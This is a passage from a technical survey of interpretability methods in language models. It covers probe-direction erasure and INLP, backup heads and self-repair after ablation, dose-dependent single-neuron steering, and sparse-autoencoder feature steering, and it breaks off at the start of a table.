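After each removal, Jiang trained a new probe on the altered activations. Probe accuracy stayed at 1.000 for the transformer's first layer on Dyck and went from 0.987 to 0.988 for Mamba's last layer on Parity. In 58 of 60 trained networks, the new probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the original's. A probe for more than two classes has several directions, and removing all of them at once made no difference either.

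Jiang explains this with a two-coordinate example. Suppose a layer stores a binary state y twice, as h = (y, y), and the probe reads the first coordinate. Projecting that out leaves (0, y). The old probe now fails, but a new one can read y from the second coordinate without loss. If the rest of the network also reads the second coordinate, task accuracy stays the same, and the experimenter wrongly concludes that the network doesn't need y. This is the pattern on Parity. If the rest of the network reads the first coordinate instead, task accuracy collapses even though the layer still stores y. On Dyck, task accuracy fell by close to a third after one direction was removed, while the new probe's accuracy did not drop.

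The second error is milder. The network did depend on that coordinate, but it doesn't follow that the network would fail because it lacked the information. Jiang could at least use energy-matched controls to rule out that any equally large disturbance would have done the same damage. These controls are random directions along which the activations vary as much as along the probe's direction, to within 20%. Removing them never reduced above-chance accuracy by more than 0.4%.

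The example depends on the probe missing one of the two copies of y. A probe that weighted both coordinates equally would point along (1, 1), and projecting that direction out of (y, y) would leave (0, 0), erasing y in one step. So the result concerns directions taken from fitted probes, and a single direction chosen another way may do better. For example, the line between the two classes' average activations points along (1, 1) here.

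Fitted probes can also find directions that carry little of the variance in a model's activations. Researchers usually rescale every coordinate to the same variance before fitting, and converting the probe's direction back to the original scale gives extra weight to coordinates that hardly vary. In Mamba-130M on Parity, the probe's direction carried no more variance than a random one. Removing it lowered accuracy by 0.02%, but this result doesn't show what the model uses.

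### Erasing until no probe works

Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) removes more directions when one is too few. It fits a linear probe, projects out the probe's directions, and repeats on what remains until no linear probe beats chance. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) had already used INLP to erase a grammatical property from BERT's activations and check whether BERT could still predict words without it.

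They found that a probe can read a property from a model's activations even when the model doesn't rely on that property to predict words. A probe could tell whether a word began a phrase with 85% accuracy, against 59% for always guessing the more common answer. Yet erasing that property from the last layer left word-prediction accuracy at 94%. Erasing part of speech reduced accuracy from 94% to 62%, while removing the same number of random directions reduced it only to 90%. They also gave the model back the correct part-of-speech labels and retrained its final step. Accuracy recovered fully, which suggests that the loss of part-of-speech information had caused the drop.

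The random control matters because INLP can remove a great deal. Elazar and colleagues had to delete 738 directions to erase grammatical relations between words. That reduced word-prediction accuracy to 7%, but deleting 738 random directions also reduced it to 12%.

Jiang applied the same method with random subspaces of the same dimension. The table shows some of the results. Losses are fractions of the accuracy above chance, so if a Parity model starts at 99% accuracy, a loss of 0.89 means its accuracy falls to about 55%.

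| Model and task | Directions removed (average) | New probe's accuracy afterwards (chance) | Loss | Loss with random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-2, Parity | 66 | 0.52 (0.50) | 0.97 | 0.00 |
| LSTM, Parity | 100 | 0.86 (0.50) | 0.97 | 0.00 |
| Transformer, Dyck | 100 | 0.31 (0.09) | 0.93 | 0.59 |
| Pythia-160M, Parity | 140 | 0.54 (0.50) | 0.71 | 0.02 |
| Mamba-130M, Parity | 255 | 0.64 (0.50) | 0.89 | 0.01 |

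This reverses the earlier conclusion. In Mamba-130M, removing one direction had reduced performance by 0.02%, but erasing the subspace reduced it by 89%. For small networks on Parity and permutation composition, erasing the subspace reduced performance by 78% to 98% in nine of the ten network-task combinations, while erasing random subspaces reduced it by at most 4%.

The evidence is uneven, though. In Jiang's refit check, Mamba-2 on Parity is the clearest case, because both the new probe and the model fell almost to chance. The LSTM lost just as much, but a new probe could still read parity with 86% accuracy. The erasure had therefore not removed the state, and by Jiang's argument the drop can't establish that the LSTM needed it. On Dyck, 100 directions make up most of a layer of 128 numbers, and deleting that many at random already does heavy damage. The comparison is fairer at 32 directions,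 where the transformer lost 83%, compared with 4% for random directions.

The random subspaces also match the erased ones only in dimension, not in variance, so they are a looser control than the energy-matched directions. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, report that INLP makes random changes to the activations besides removing its target. Those changes could make a property look necessary when it isn't. The paper reports that two alternatives are more selective, LEACE and mean projection, which removes the direction between class averages.

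### Nonlinear codes and larger models

INLP stops when *linear* probes fail, so a state stored in a nonlinear form can survive it. In one of the four Mamba networks trained on Parity, removing 23 directions from the last layer brought new probes down to 51% accuracy, but the network still solved the task. Little computation remained after that layer, so the network may have been reading parity in a form that linear probes miss.

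At the layers Jiang examined most closely, a small nonlinear probe beat the linear one by at most 0.75 percentage points on intact activations. That is mildly reassuring, but it doesn't show what such a probe could recover after an erasure. There is also no general method for erasing nonlinear information. Jiang cites an earlier attempt that blocked the kind of nonlinear probe it was designed against but not another kind.

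Small networks on formal tasks are good for exposing a faulty test, because the experimenter knows what the network has to compute. They are a weaker guide to how large models store information. The two pretrained models already held the state more redundantly than the small networks did. Only 4 of 16 runs on them reached chance, even with up to 256 directions removed, so Jiang treats the losses of 0.71 and 0.89 as lower bounds. Jiang also probed two models with 1.4 billion parameters without fine-tuning them, but parity was barely readable (55% and 56%), so there was nothing to erase.

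The pretrained models did show the same pattern as the work on stored facts, where the layer in which tracing located a fact was not the best layer to edit. In Mamba-130M on Dyck, the probe was most accurate at the last layer (99%). Removing its direction there reduced accuracy by 0.7%, while doing the same four layers earlier reduced it by 46%.

### Backup heads

Even after a thorough removal at one layer, the information may become readable again in later layers. Elazar and colleagues erased part of speech from single layers of BERT and then trained probes on the layers above. When they erased it from one of the first seven layers, the later probes lost only 6 to 13 percentage points. Part of this recovery probably comes from the nonlinear traces INLP leaves behind. Refitting a probe at the layer of the removal can't detect the recovery, because it appears only further up.

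Later components can also change what they do when an earlier one is missing. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-known case, in which GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Wang and colleagues traced this answer to a circuit of 26 attention heads, including three "name movers" that copy the right name to the output. When they replaced the name movers' outputs with averages over sentences containing three unrelated names (mean ablation), other heads that normally contribute little began copying the name instead. They called these heads backup name movers.

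*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how much the backups mask the effect of removing name movers. GPT-2 small scores the right name 2.57 logits above the wrong one, and removing all three name movers changed this gap by only 0.28. Removing the three together with eight known backups did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. As in the toy network with a threshold of one unit, ablating heads one at a time underestimates the contribution of both groups.

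Gong and colleagues look for backups by ablating each head twice, once in the intact model and once with the name movers already removed, and ranking heads by how much the effect of ablation grows. This ranking placed a true backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that uses only the intact model. When they instead removed other sets of three heads that disturbed the output about as much, the ranking did no better than chance at finding the backups, so the backups respond specifically to the loss of the name movers.

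### How much later layers restore

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, measured compensation in a language model with 7 billion parameters as it completed factual statements. They compared each layer's direct effect on the answer's logit with its total effect, which is how far the logit falls when researchers ablate the layer and let later layers respond. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, even though ablating a layer can also disrupt the layers after it. In the middle layers, changes in later layers restored about 70% of the loss. The model had been trained without dropout, a method that randomly switches off parts of a network during training and that Wang and colleagues had suspected of teaching models to keep backups.

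Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended this to single attention heads and ordinary text. They defined self-repair as

self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head adds 0.5 to the right token's logit and ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, in several model families. It was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it more than made up for the head's lost contribution, so ablating a useful head improved the prediction.

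Some self-repair involves no backup. Removing a head's output tends to shrink the residual stream, and the final rescaling step then enlarges everything that remains, including the support for the right answer. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that this rescaling accounts for up to about 30% of self-repair.

### Backups or counterweights

Rushing and Nanda found another mechanism in which no other component takes over the ablated component's role. Suppose a head adds x to a logit and a later neuron responds to the head's output by adding −0.7x, for a net contribution of 0.3x. Ablating the head also removes the neuron's response, so the logit falls by 0.3x rather than the x predicted by the head's direct effect.

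Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair in general works like this. They asked four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried just over half of the preference for the right answer. Ahmad and colleagues moved these neurons in steps from their normal value to the value they take on the opposite statement, and measured how much later components contributed. For 68 of the 81 components they tested, the contribution changed roughly along a straight line, with no threshold at which a backup switched on. Of these, 52 were counterweights, which opposed the answer less as the main neurons' signal weakened. In GPT-2 small's name circuit, seven of the ten heads they could test changed in the same way, and all seven were counterweights.

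They attribute at most 4.5% of the compensation to rescaling, far below Rushing and Nanda's estimate. The interventions differed, and replacing a neuron's value with another natural value doesn't necessarily shrink the residual stream, as removal does.

Ahmad and colleagues also show why setting a neuron to zero can be a poor way to remove its signal. If a neuron has activation 3 on a true statement and 5 on its false counterpart, the midpoint, 4, carries no signal either way. Zero is on the same side of that midpoint as 3 but four times as far away, so setting the neuron to zero would give later layers a much stronger signal than usual that the statement is true.

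It is unclear how far the straight-line account extends, because the evidence for it comes from one kind of question and the name circuit, where three of the ten heads didn't fit. The idea that later layers react only to the size of a disturbance looks weaker. Gong and colleagues' control is evidence against it, as is *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026), a study of an image model. The study compared removing a block with disturbances of the same size that were unrelated to what the block computed, and found that compensation depended on the block's content.

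What a small drop after ablation means depends on whether the component has a backup or a counterweight. A head with a counterweight makes only a small net difference to the output, and ablation measures that difference correctly. A head with a backup may produce most of the behaviour in the intact model, but it isn't necessary by the definition used so far, because the behaviour continues without it. It would be wrong to infer from this that the intact model doesn't use the head.

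Ablation can also produce the opposite error, making a component look more necessary than it is. In what Rushing and Nanda call downstream breakage, the ablation puts the network in a state that no input would produce, and later components perform worse. The drop in performance then includes damage unrelated to the information the component carried. This may have happened when Yavuz zeroed the 12 neurons whose signal was nearly constant.

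### Self-repair and model size

Ablating single components reveals less when backups and counterweights make up for the loss. In the one direct comparison of model sizes, larger models made up for less of it. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues, 2026) ablated name-copying heads in six Pythia models with between 410 million and 12 billion parameters, and compared the models at the point where the ablated heads' lost contribution came to 0.5 logits. The smallest model recovered slightly more than the full amount, while the largest remained about 0.38 logits short.

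Much of the difference comes from heads that push the predicted name down. In the smallest model, these heads normally subtract about 1.1 logits, a quarter of the model's preference for the right name. In the largest, they subtract 0.2, so there is less suppression to lift when the name-copying heads fail. True backup heads also compensated less in the larger models.

This evidence comes from one task and mainly one family of models, and McGrath and colleagues saw 70% restored in a 7-billion-parameter model on a different task. Jiang had to remove more directions from the wider networks, which suggests that redundancy within a layer instead increases with size. A null result from ablating one attention head may therefore be more trustworthy in a larger model than in a small one, while a null result from removing one probe direction is probably less trustworthy.

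## Neurons that switch arithmetic and language: how the effect depends on dose

Ablation removes a component's entire contribution, but a push can vary in strength, and its effect can depend on that strength. With a gentle push to a certain neuron in Llama-3.1-8B, the model still adds correctly. A stronger push makes it answer "3 + 4 =" with "3 × 4 = 12", and an even stronger one makes its output incoherent. Someone who tried only one strength could conclude that the neuron does nothing, that it controls arithmetic, or that it breaks the model.

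In *Leverage Is Not Reach*, Liu (2026) found this neuron and proposed a unit of dose that makes such results comparable. Liu also proposed a rule for when pushing a single neuron can control a behaviour, and tested its predictions.

### A unit of dose

Liu writes r for the residual stream at the neuron's layer and v for the neuron's write direction (h and w in the earlier formulas). A push of dose t changes the stream to

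r(t) = r + t·v

In most models this is the same as raising the neuron's activation by t. The number t means little on its own, because write directions differ in length and so do residual streams. Liu therefore compares it with

B = ‖r‖ / ‖v‖

where ‖r‖ is the length of r, measured once on generic text. B is the dose at which the added vector is as long as the stream itself. The rescaled dose is

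g = t/B = t‖v‖ / ‖r‖

Because later blocks rescale the stream before reading it, what matters is how far the push has turned it towards v. Liu measures this with the cosine of the angle between r(t) and v, here called the alignment. Unrelated vectors in a space of thousands of dimensions are nearly at right angles, and Liu found that r and v usually are too. The vectors r and t·v then form the short sides of a right triangle whose longest side is r(t), which gives

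alignment = t‖v‖ / √(‖r‖² + t²‖v‖²) = g / √(1 + g²)

The alignment is 0 with no push and approaches 1 as the dose grows, while the original stream keeps 1/√(1 + g²) of its strength. Alignments in six models matched the formula to two decimal places at every dose. This close match is not very surprising, because the formula follows from trigonometry if the push is at a right angle to the original stream.

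Liu's rule for whether a neuron can control a behaviour coherently uses two thresholds. The trigger is the alignment at which the behaviour changes. The collapse ceiling is the alignment at which the output becomes repetitive or scrambled. Under the rule, coherent control is possible if the trigger is lower than the ceiling, and the range between them is the control window.

Suppose ‖r‖ = 100 and ‖v‖ = 2, so that B = 50, and suppose the trigger is 0.30 and the ceiling 0.84. Solving the formula for the dose gives

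t = B · c / √(1 − c²)

for an alignment of c. The trigger then corresponds to a dose of about 16 and the ceiling to a dose of about 77.

| Dose t | g | Alignment | Strength left in the original stream | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1.00 | no change |
| 16 | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.95 | behaviour switches |
| 50 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.71 | switched and coherent |
| 77 | 1.54 | 0.84 | 0.54 | output starts to collapse |
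| 150 | 3.00 | 0.95 | 0.32 | collapsed |

A dose of 30 would work well for this neuron. A neuron whose write direction is five times as long has B = 10, so the same dose gives g = 3, far beyond the ceiling. A neuron whose write direction is a quarter as long has B = 200, so the dose gives an alignment of 0.15, too little to have any effect. An experimenter who used 30 throughout would report one controlling neuron, one destructive neuron and one inert neuron, even if all three had the same window.

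### The arithmetic and language neurons

Liu looked for candidates by running contrasting prompts, ranking neurons by how much their activations differed, and pushing the top ones. The arithmetic neuron is number 13312 in layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B. Its effect is easy to score by checking whether the answer equals the product. The model adds until the alignment reaches about 0.3, then switches sharply to multiplying. Its output begins to degrade at about 0.75, and the ceiling is near 0.84. The switch occurs only when the push runs against the write direction, so raising the activation would not cause it, as with the "John" neuron.

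The language neuron is number 347 in layer 25 of Qwen3-4B. Its trigger is 0.32 and its ceiling is 0.84. Between these values, the model answered all 12 test prompts, which were English questions such as "What is a computer?", in fluent Chinese. It also answered in Chinese when the prompt told it to use only English. The arithmetic neuron similarly overrode worked examples of addition in the prompt.

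For comparison with each neuron, Liu pushed ten random neurons from the same layer with about the same B. None switched the operator or the language, and the model kept producing correct sums or fluent English. The switch is therefore unlikely to result from the size of the push alone. But ten neurons are a small sample, and the result is compatible with up to 28% of the layer's neurons having such an effect.

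At the upper end of the window, the behaviour can continue after the text stops making sense. At the ceiling, the language neuron still produces Chinese characters, but they form repetitive nonsense, and a detector that only checked for Chinese would count this as success. Liu therefore counted a switch only if the text was varied enough. The usual measure of variety, the share of distinct word pairs, uses spaces to separate words, so it gives Chinese text a perfect score whatever it contains. For Chinese, Liu counted distinct characters instead.

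The dose needed to trigger the switch also depends on how much text the model generates. At an alignment of 0.30 or more, the language neuron changes the first word. At 0.20, the model writes about 96 tokens before Chinese appears, and below about 0.18 Chinese never appears. With the arithmetic neuron, the product never appears before the eighth token, however strong the intervention. Liu takes this as a sign that the switch develops as the model writes. Part of the delay may be trivial, since the answer in "3 + 4 = 12" only comes at about the eighth token.

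When Liu stopped pushing the neuron partway through an answer, the model mostly went back to adding, but it usually carried on in Chinese. The Chinese text already written was enough to cause this, so the neuron isn't responsible. Given a Chinese opening and no push, the model continued in Chinese on 11 of 12 prompts, compared with none when it started from its usual English opening.

These experiments show that the two neurons are sufficient for the switch at certain doses, but provide much less evidence about what the neurons do normally. With a few exceptions, the neurons' own activity leaves the alignment close to zero, while a trigger of 0.3 requires an added vector almost a third as long as the whole residual stream. Because this is so far from normal activity, neither neuron would meet Kupfermann and Weiss's standard for a command neuron. Tigges and colleagues generated texts that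 made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens, so neurons can be more active than they are on ordinary text, but this doesn't show that any prompt could reach a trigger. An ablation would be needed to test whether Llama needs neuron 13312 for ordinary multiplication.

### Behaviours without a switch

Some behaviours seem to have no such neuron. Liu looked for one that would make Llama-3.1-8B answer in JSON, a structured data format, instead of prose. Liu pushed 1,200 neurons across eight layers and found none. In a wider search, Liu scored all 57,344 neurons in four layers by how much they raised the probability of an opening brace, then tested the top 24 in each layer. Many made the model produce the brace, but none made it produce valid JSON on most prompts. The model wrote valid JSON every time when simply asked for it.

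A search for a neuron that reverses the order of a sorted list also failed. The best neuron seemed to work on two of twelve lists (17%), but reading the successful outputs showed that pushing it had mostly scrambled the sorting. Both lists began with their largest number, which makes it easy for scrambled sorting to produce descending order, and pushing many unrelated neurons had the same effect on them.

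Where a neuron does control a behaviour, its trigger can be much higher than 0.3. For example, neuron 3742 in layer 8 of Qwen3.5-2B, which makes the model call every simple sum "mathematically impossible", has a trigger of about 0.6.

### How much of the window is predictable

As Liu acknowledges, the rule is close to a definition. Coherent control just means that the behaviour changes before the output collapses. The rule is informative only if one can work out the two thresholds before intervening on the neuron.

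To measure the ceiling, Liu pushed 24 random neurons in each model and recorded the dose at which the text became repetitive. In seven models from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Phi families, the average collapse dose was between 1.37 and 1.79 times B, which corresponds to alignments of 0.81 to 0.87. In Gemma-3-4B it was only 0.31 times B, an alignment of 0.30. Individual neurons varied a good deal around these averages, with a standard deviation of 29–37% of the mean in the Qwen and Llama models.

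Liu attributes Gemma's fragility to its residual stream, where nearly all of the length lies in a single dimension. If a stream has length 100 but the part that carries most of the information has length 20, an added vector of length 31 is short compared with the whole stream but longer than that part. The explanation is plausible, but it is based on one model. Phi-3.5's stream is also quite concentrated, though far less than Gemma's, and it was about as robust as the others. Across the eight models, the correlation between concentration and fragility wasn't statistically significant.

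Liu then predicted the ceilings for fifteen more neurons in five models before pushing them. The predictions were off by 0.14 on average, and by about 0.07 for neurons in the first four-fifths of the layers. An error of 0.14 considerably changes the dose at which the output is expected to collapse. In the worked example, if the true ceiling were 0.70 instead of 0.84, the output would collapse at a dose of 49 instead of 77.

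Liu was less successful at predicting whether a neuron had a window at all, getting 11 of the 15 right. Ten of them had one, so always guessing "open" would have scored 10. Liu therefore treats the ceiling error as the real result. None of the 15 contradicted the rule, but this is weak evidence, because Liu counted a neuron that never affected the behaviour as having a closed window, not as a failure. All 15 came from a part of the study on refusal, where Liu also found that a response can change in style without changing in content. The test did not include the arithmetic and language neurons.

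The theory thus lets an experimenter estimate roughly what dose will break the output (the ceiling), but the experimenter has to test the neuron to find out whether a useful effect appears at a lower dose (the trigger). Before the test, Liu could only assign each neuron a typical trigger for its type of behaviour and its depth in the network, and the measured values were often far from it. Liu also tried to predict triggers from responses to small doses, but random neurons from the same layers responded about as much as the controlling ones, so these responses did not predict the effects of large doses.

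### Three ways to have no window

Liu found three reasons why a neuron may offer no coherent control:

- The ceiling can be lower than the trigger, so the output collapses before the behaviour changes. Liu found this in Gemma-3. The Gemma neurons tested there had nothing to do with arithmetic or language, and since those switches need an alignment of only about 0.3, almost exactly Gemma's ceiling, it is hard to say which would come first.
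- The neuron may be unable to turn the stream far enough. Gemma rescales the output of each MLP block before adding it to the residual stream, which limits what any one neuron can contribute. Even with extreme activations, single neurons reached an alignment of at most 0.19. Adding the vector directly to the stream avoids the limit but then runs into the low ceiling.
- The neuron may sit too close to the output. Two neurons in the last layers of Qwen models had no effect on the behaviour at any coherent dose, presumably because too few layers remained to act on the change.

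So in Gemma, changing the neuron's activation has a different effect from adding its write direction to the residual stream. Liu treats the two as one operation in the other models.

### Why the gradient missed the arithmetic neuron

Pushing every neuron at several doses takes a lot of compute, so researchers often rank neurons by a gradient instead. They choose a margin M, such as one answer's score minus another's, and calculate how fast M would change under a tiny push along each neuron's write direction. In a pool of 61 neurons, the arithmetic neuron ranked last by this measure, with a score of −0.08 that Liu regards as noise.

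A tiny push and a large one can have quite different effects. If c is the alignment, one can approximate the margin by

M(c) = M₀ + s·c + ½k·c²

where s is the slope that the gradient measures and k is the curvature. Take a margin that starts at −3 and has to rise above 0 for the behaviour to switch. A neuron with s = 2 and k = 0 gets a good gradient score, yet at an alignment of 0.84 it has raised the margin only to −1.3, and the output collapses before anything switches. A neuron with s = 0 and k = 80 gets a score of zero but crosses the threshold at an alignment of 0.27. The numbers are invented, but in the pool of 61 the arithmetic neuron did rank first by curvature.

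Another problem with ranking by gradient is that it favours neurons that wreck the output at low doses. Within a layer, the score grows with the length of the write direction, and neurons with long write directions have a small B.

High curvature doesn't reliably identify neurons that affect arithmetic. Liu scanned 200 neurons in two Qwen models, and those with the highest curvature, up to six times that of the Llama neuron, had no reliable effect on arithmetic. The curvature formula doesn't predict the trigger either.

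Liu's account of the arithmetic neuron is also not fully consistent, describing it in one place as writing away from the direction that separates the two answers and in another as writing partly along it. A simpler explanation for much of the neuron's low gradient rank may be that the gradient concerned the next token, whereas the model writes the product about eight tokens later. This can't fully explain the low rankings, because the language neuron changes the first word and still ranked in the bottom few percent by gradient. Liu limits the conclusion to this kind of local gradient and makes no claim about methods that add up gradients over a range of activations, such as the one Dai and colleagues used to find knowledge neurons.

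Such methods do well at a different task. Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness to Refusal*, compared ways of finding the parts of a model that matter least. Their units were rows of weight matrices in both the attention and MLP blocks, each of which produces one number. They ranked all the rows in a model, set the lowest-ranked 30% to zero and measured perplexity on Wikipedia text. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B:

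| Ranking method | Perplexity after zeroing the "least important" 30% |
|---|---|
| Random | 762,286 |
| Average activation | 139,874 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 830 |
| Integrated gradients | 98 |
| Last two combined | 66 |

The last three methods are attribution methods, which estimate how much each row contributes to the output. They were far better than the alternatives in all five models tested, but the damage was still large, so the rows are only relatively "dispensable". In the smallest model, the combined method raised perplexity from 16.5 to 149.

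Eswar and colleagues also found that a ranking can be repeatable without being accurate. Ranking by average activation gave almost the same order from 8 text samples as from 128, with a correlation of 0.994. The most accurate methods were somewhat less stable.

These results are compatible with Liu's. Integrated gradients cover the range from zero to the normal value, which is the right range for predicting the effect of removal. A neuron that is nearly silent on ordinary text contributes little, so an attribution method would correctly classify it as dispensable, but it might still switch a behaviour when pushed far outside its usual range. The studies also differ in scale and in what they measure. Liu studies the effect of one neuron on one behaviour, while Eswar and colleagues study the effect of several hundred thousand rows on general prediction. Eswar and colleagues explicitly don't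 claim that the top-ranked rows are necessary.

### A controlling neuron found by attribution

Attribution can find neurons that control a specific behaviour, at least when the model is already using them. Arora and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 50 questions of the form "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", which require the model to get from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. They scored each neuron by multiplying its activation by a gradient, which they calculated in a copy of the model with linear approximations in place of its nonlinear steps.

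For the Dallas question, this produced 257 neurons. They picked 23 with informative descriptions, sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital", and multiplied each group's activations by a factor between −4 and 4. Scaling five of the six groups changed the model's top answer in ways that made sense. For example, suppressing the "Texas" group led the model to name the capitals of other states. Scaling the sixth group, for the concept of a state, did not change the top answer. The test is lenient because they could choose the factor for each group separately.

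The more demanding test used a single neuron on all 50 questions. Neuron 8079 in layer 23 had the highest attribution in the "say a capital" group. Arora and colleagues multiplied its activation by factors from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.25 and recorded the probabilities of the capital, the state and the city in the question. For most questions, changing this activation could switch the top answer from the capital to the state, for example from "Austin" to "Texas". They take this as evidence that the model works out the state as a step towards finding its capital.

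This neuron is better evidence of control in ordinary use than the arithmetic neuron. The experiment never raised its activation above twice the normal value, so it stayed fairly close to conditions that might occur without intervention. But the effect is too narrow to call the neuron a switch, since it failed on some of the 50 questions, which all had the same form. Attribution multiplies the gradient by the neuron's activation, so it favours neurons that are already active on the prompt and can miss inactive ones that Liu's pushes would reveal.

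### A census of Qwen3-8B

Liu tested selected neurons, but an informal project, the *Neuron Persona Library*, tested every MLP neuron in Qwen3-8B. It pushed each of the 442,368 neurons up and then down while asking the model "Who are you?" The unaltered model replies that it is Qwen, a language model developed by Alibaba Cloud. In 34,220 of the 884,736 replies, or 3.9%, the altered model claimed to be someone or something other than an AI; for example, it said it was a smallpox virus when neuron 271 in layer 7 was pushed up.

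The doses are easy to compare with Liu's, because the census also scaled each push to the length of the residual stream. It began at g = 1.25 (an alignment of 0.78). If the reply was incoherent, it tried again at 1.0, 0.75 and finally 0.5 (an alignment of 0.45), and kept the coherent reply from the strongest push. The model gave 1,891,603 replies including repeats, and no push had more than three repeats, so at least 38% of the pushes must have produced incoherent text at the first strength. That fits the spread Liu found around an average collapse dose of about 1.4 to 1.6 times B in other Qwen models.

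So most of the replies came from near the upper end of the window, where the output is unstable. When the experimenters changed only how they grouped prompts into batches, about a third of replies under strong pushes changed. The model always picked its most probable next token, so random sampling can't explain this. Tiny rounding differences probably can, if the push has left several continuations almost equally likely. Clear personas were more stable. The experimenters reran 580 of them, and 536 appeared again in all three groupings.

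The 3.9% figure is rough, since an AI model sorted the replies into categories and no human checked its labels. The census compared the results with the unaltered model, not with the effects of random vectors of the same length, so a strong push in almost any direction may produce some of these personas. It also used a single question, and a neuron that makes the model claim to be a virus when asked who it is might not do so in other contexts. Still, the census shows that many neurons can change this one answer. An experimenter who stopped after finding one neuron that makes Qwen3-8B deny being an AI would have missed thousands of others.

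### Neurons as units of control

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that researchers had been wrong to treat single neurons as uninterpretable mixtures of unrelated concepts. His working hypothesis is that about 90% of neuron poles (the positive and negative sides of a neuron's activation) have one main function. The debate that followed is mostly about whether neurons are understandable, but two parts of it are relevant to controlling behaviour.

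The effect of intervening on a single neuron may also depend on how many neurons a model uses at a time. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 models has to keep active on a token for its prediction loss to rise by no more than 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. When a prediction draws on that many neurons, removing one will seldom change it, even if that neuron has a clear function. But pushing a neuron at a trigger of 0.3 adds a vector almost a third as long as the whole residual stream, which outweighs thousands of ordinary contributions. As models grow, removing a single neuron may therefore have less effect, while pushing one may remain just as effective.

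The other question is whether a neuron's apparent job predicts the effect of steering with it. Shone and Dunlap chose neurons by the texts that activate them and by what they add to the output, then used those neurons' write directions as steering vectors. These steered behaviour about as well as vectors from trained methods. This is better evidence for neurons as control points than any count of how many have one job, because it tests whether a neuron's description predicts behaviour. A description may still hold only within a range of doses. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single vector that steers a model towards four different tasks at four different strengths, although that vector was not a neuron's own.

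## Sparse-autoencoder features: side effects and comparison with other methods

Few researchers have steered models with single neurons in recent years. Most interpretability tools use directions that have to be trained first, and the best-known source of these is the sparse autoencoder. Its directions, called features, come with readable labels, so a researcher can choose a feature by its label and turn it up. This often changes the model's behaviour, but the label is a poor guide to what will change, and prompting the model worked better on the main benchmark.

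### What a sparse autoencoder does

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rewrites the residual stream h at one layer as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary. In its basic form it has two steps:

fᵢ = max(0, eᵢ·h + bᵢ)

ĥ = b₀ + Σ fᵢdᵢ

The number fᵢ is the activation of feature i. The vector eᵢ and the offset bᵢ determine when the feature is active, and dᵢ is the direction it contributes to the reconstruction ĥ. Training minimises

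‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term in the training loss penalises poor reconstruction. The second penalises feature activity, so most features are at zero on any given token. No term refers to concepts or behaviour. After training, a person or another language model labels a feature by looking at the texts on which it is most active and describing what they have in common.

To clamp feature i at a value c, an experimenter changes the stream to

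h′ = h + (c − fᵢ)dᵢ

If the feature's activation is 2 and c is 40, clamping adds 38 times dᵢ. Unlike ordinary steering, clamping sets the feature to a fixed level. Neither method changes the part of h that the SAE fails to reconstruct.

### Golden Gate Claude

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's commercial models. Anthropic reported that one feature was active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages. When the researchers clamped this feature to ten times its highest recorded activation, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. In May 2024, Anthropic made a version of this model, Golden Gate Claude, available to the public for 24 hours. Eighteen months later, Louapre (2025) knew of no public reproduction and attempted one in *The Eiffel Tower Llama*, using an open model and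 a different landmark.

The demonstration made feature steering famous, but it was weak evidence of control. It showed that the feature could make the model talk about the bridge when set to a level the model would never reach by itself. According to *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, the name that *Scaling Monosemanticity* gave the feature describes only its strongest activations, and the feature is active mostly on text unrelated to the bridge.

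### The social-bias trial

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) measured the effects of steering rather than relying on such demonstrations. The team chose 29 of Claude 3 Sonnet's millions of features, most of them related to social bias or politics, and added a multiple of each feature's direction to the residual stream at every token, including the tokens of the question. They tried nine steering factors between −20 and 20.

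They ran every feature through four tests. BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions, measures nine kinds of social bias. A second set of questions asks for opinions on abortion and immigration. The other two tests, MMLU (general knowledge) and PubMedQA (biomedical research), check capability.

Accuracy on the capability tests stayed close to normal for factors between −5 and 5, but fell sharply outside that range. The range was much the same for all 29 features, which surprised the team. Liu's account of dose may explain this. If the features' directions are about equally long, the same factor turns the residual stream by about the same angle for every feature, so the output should start to break down at about the same factor.

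Steering can affect a model's writing even when the model scores well on multiple-choice tests. The *Appendix to “Evaluating Feature Steering”* (Durmus et al., 2024) gives an example in which the model has to complete "I asked the nurse a question, and". Unsteered, it offered six completions, some with "he" and some with "she". With the "gender bias awareness" feature set to 5, it gave one completion, with "she", and added a remark about nursing being historically female. At 12, it ignored the sentence and talked about men in elementary teaching.

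Within the safe range, steering changed the answers to the bias and opinion questions. The table shows Anthropic's figures for the change as the steering factor rose from −5 to 5. These figures seem to be in percentage points.

| Feature | Effect on the topic in its label | Effect on another topic |
|---|---|---|
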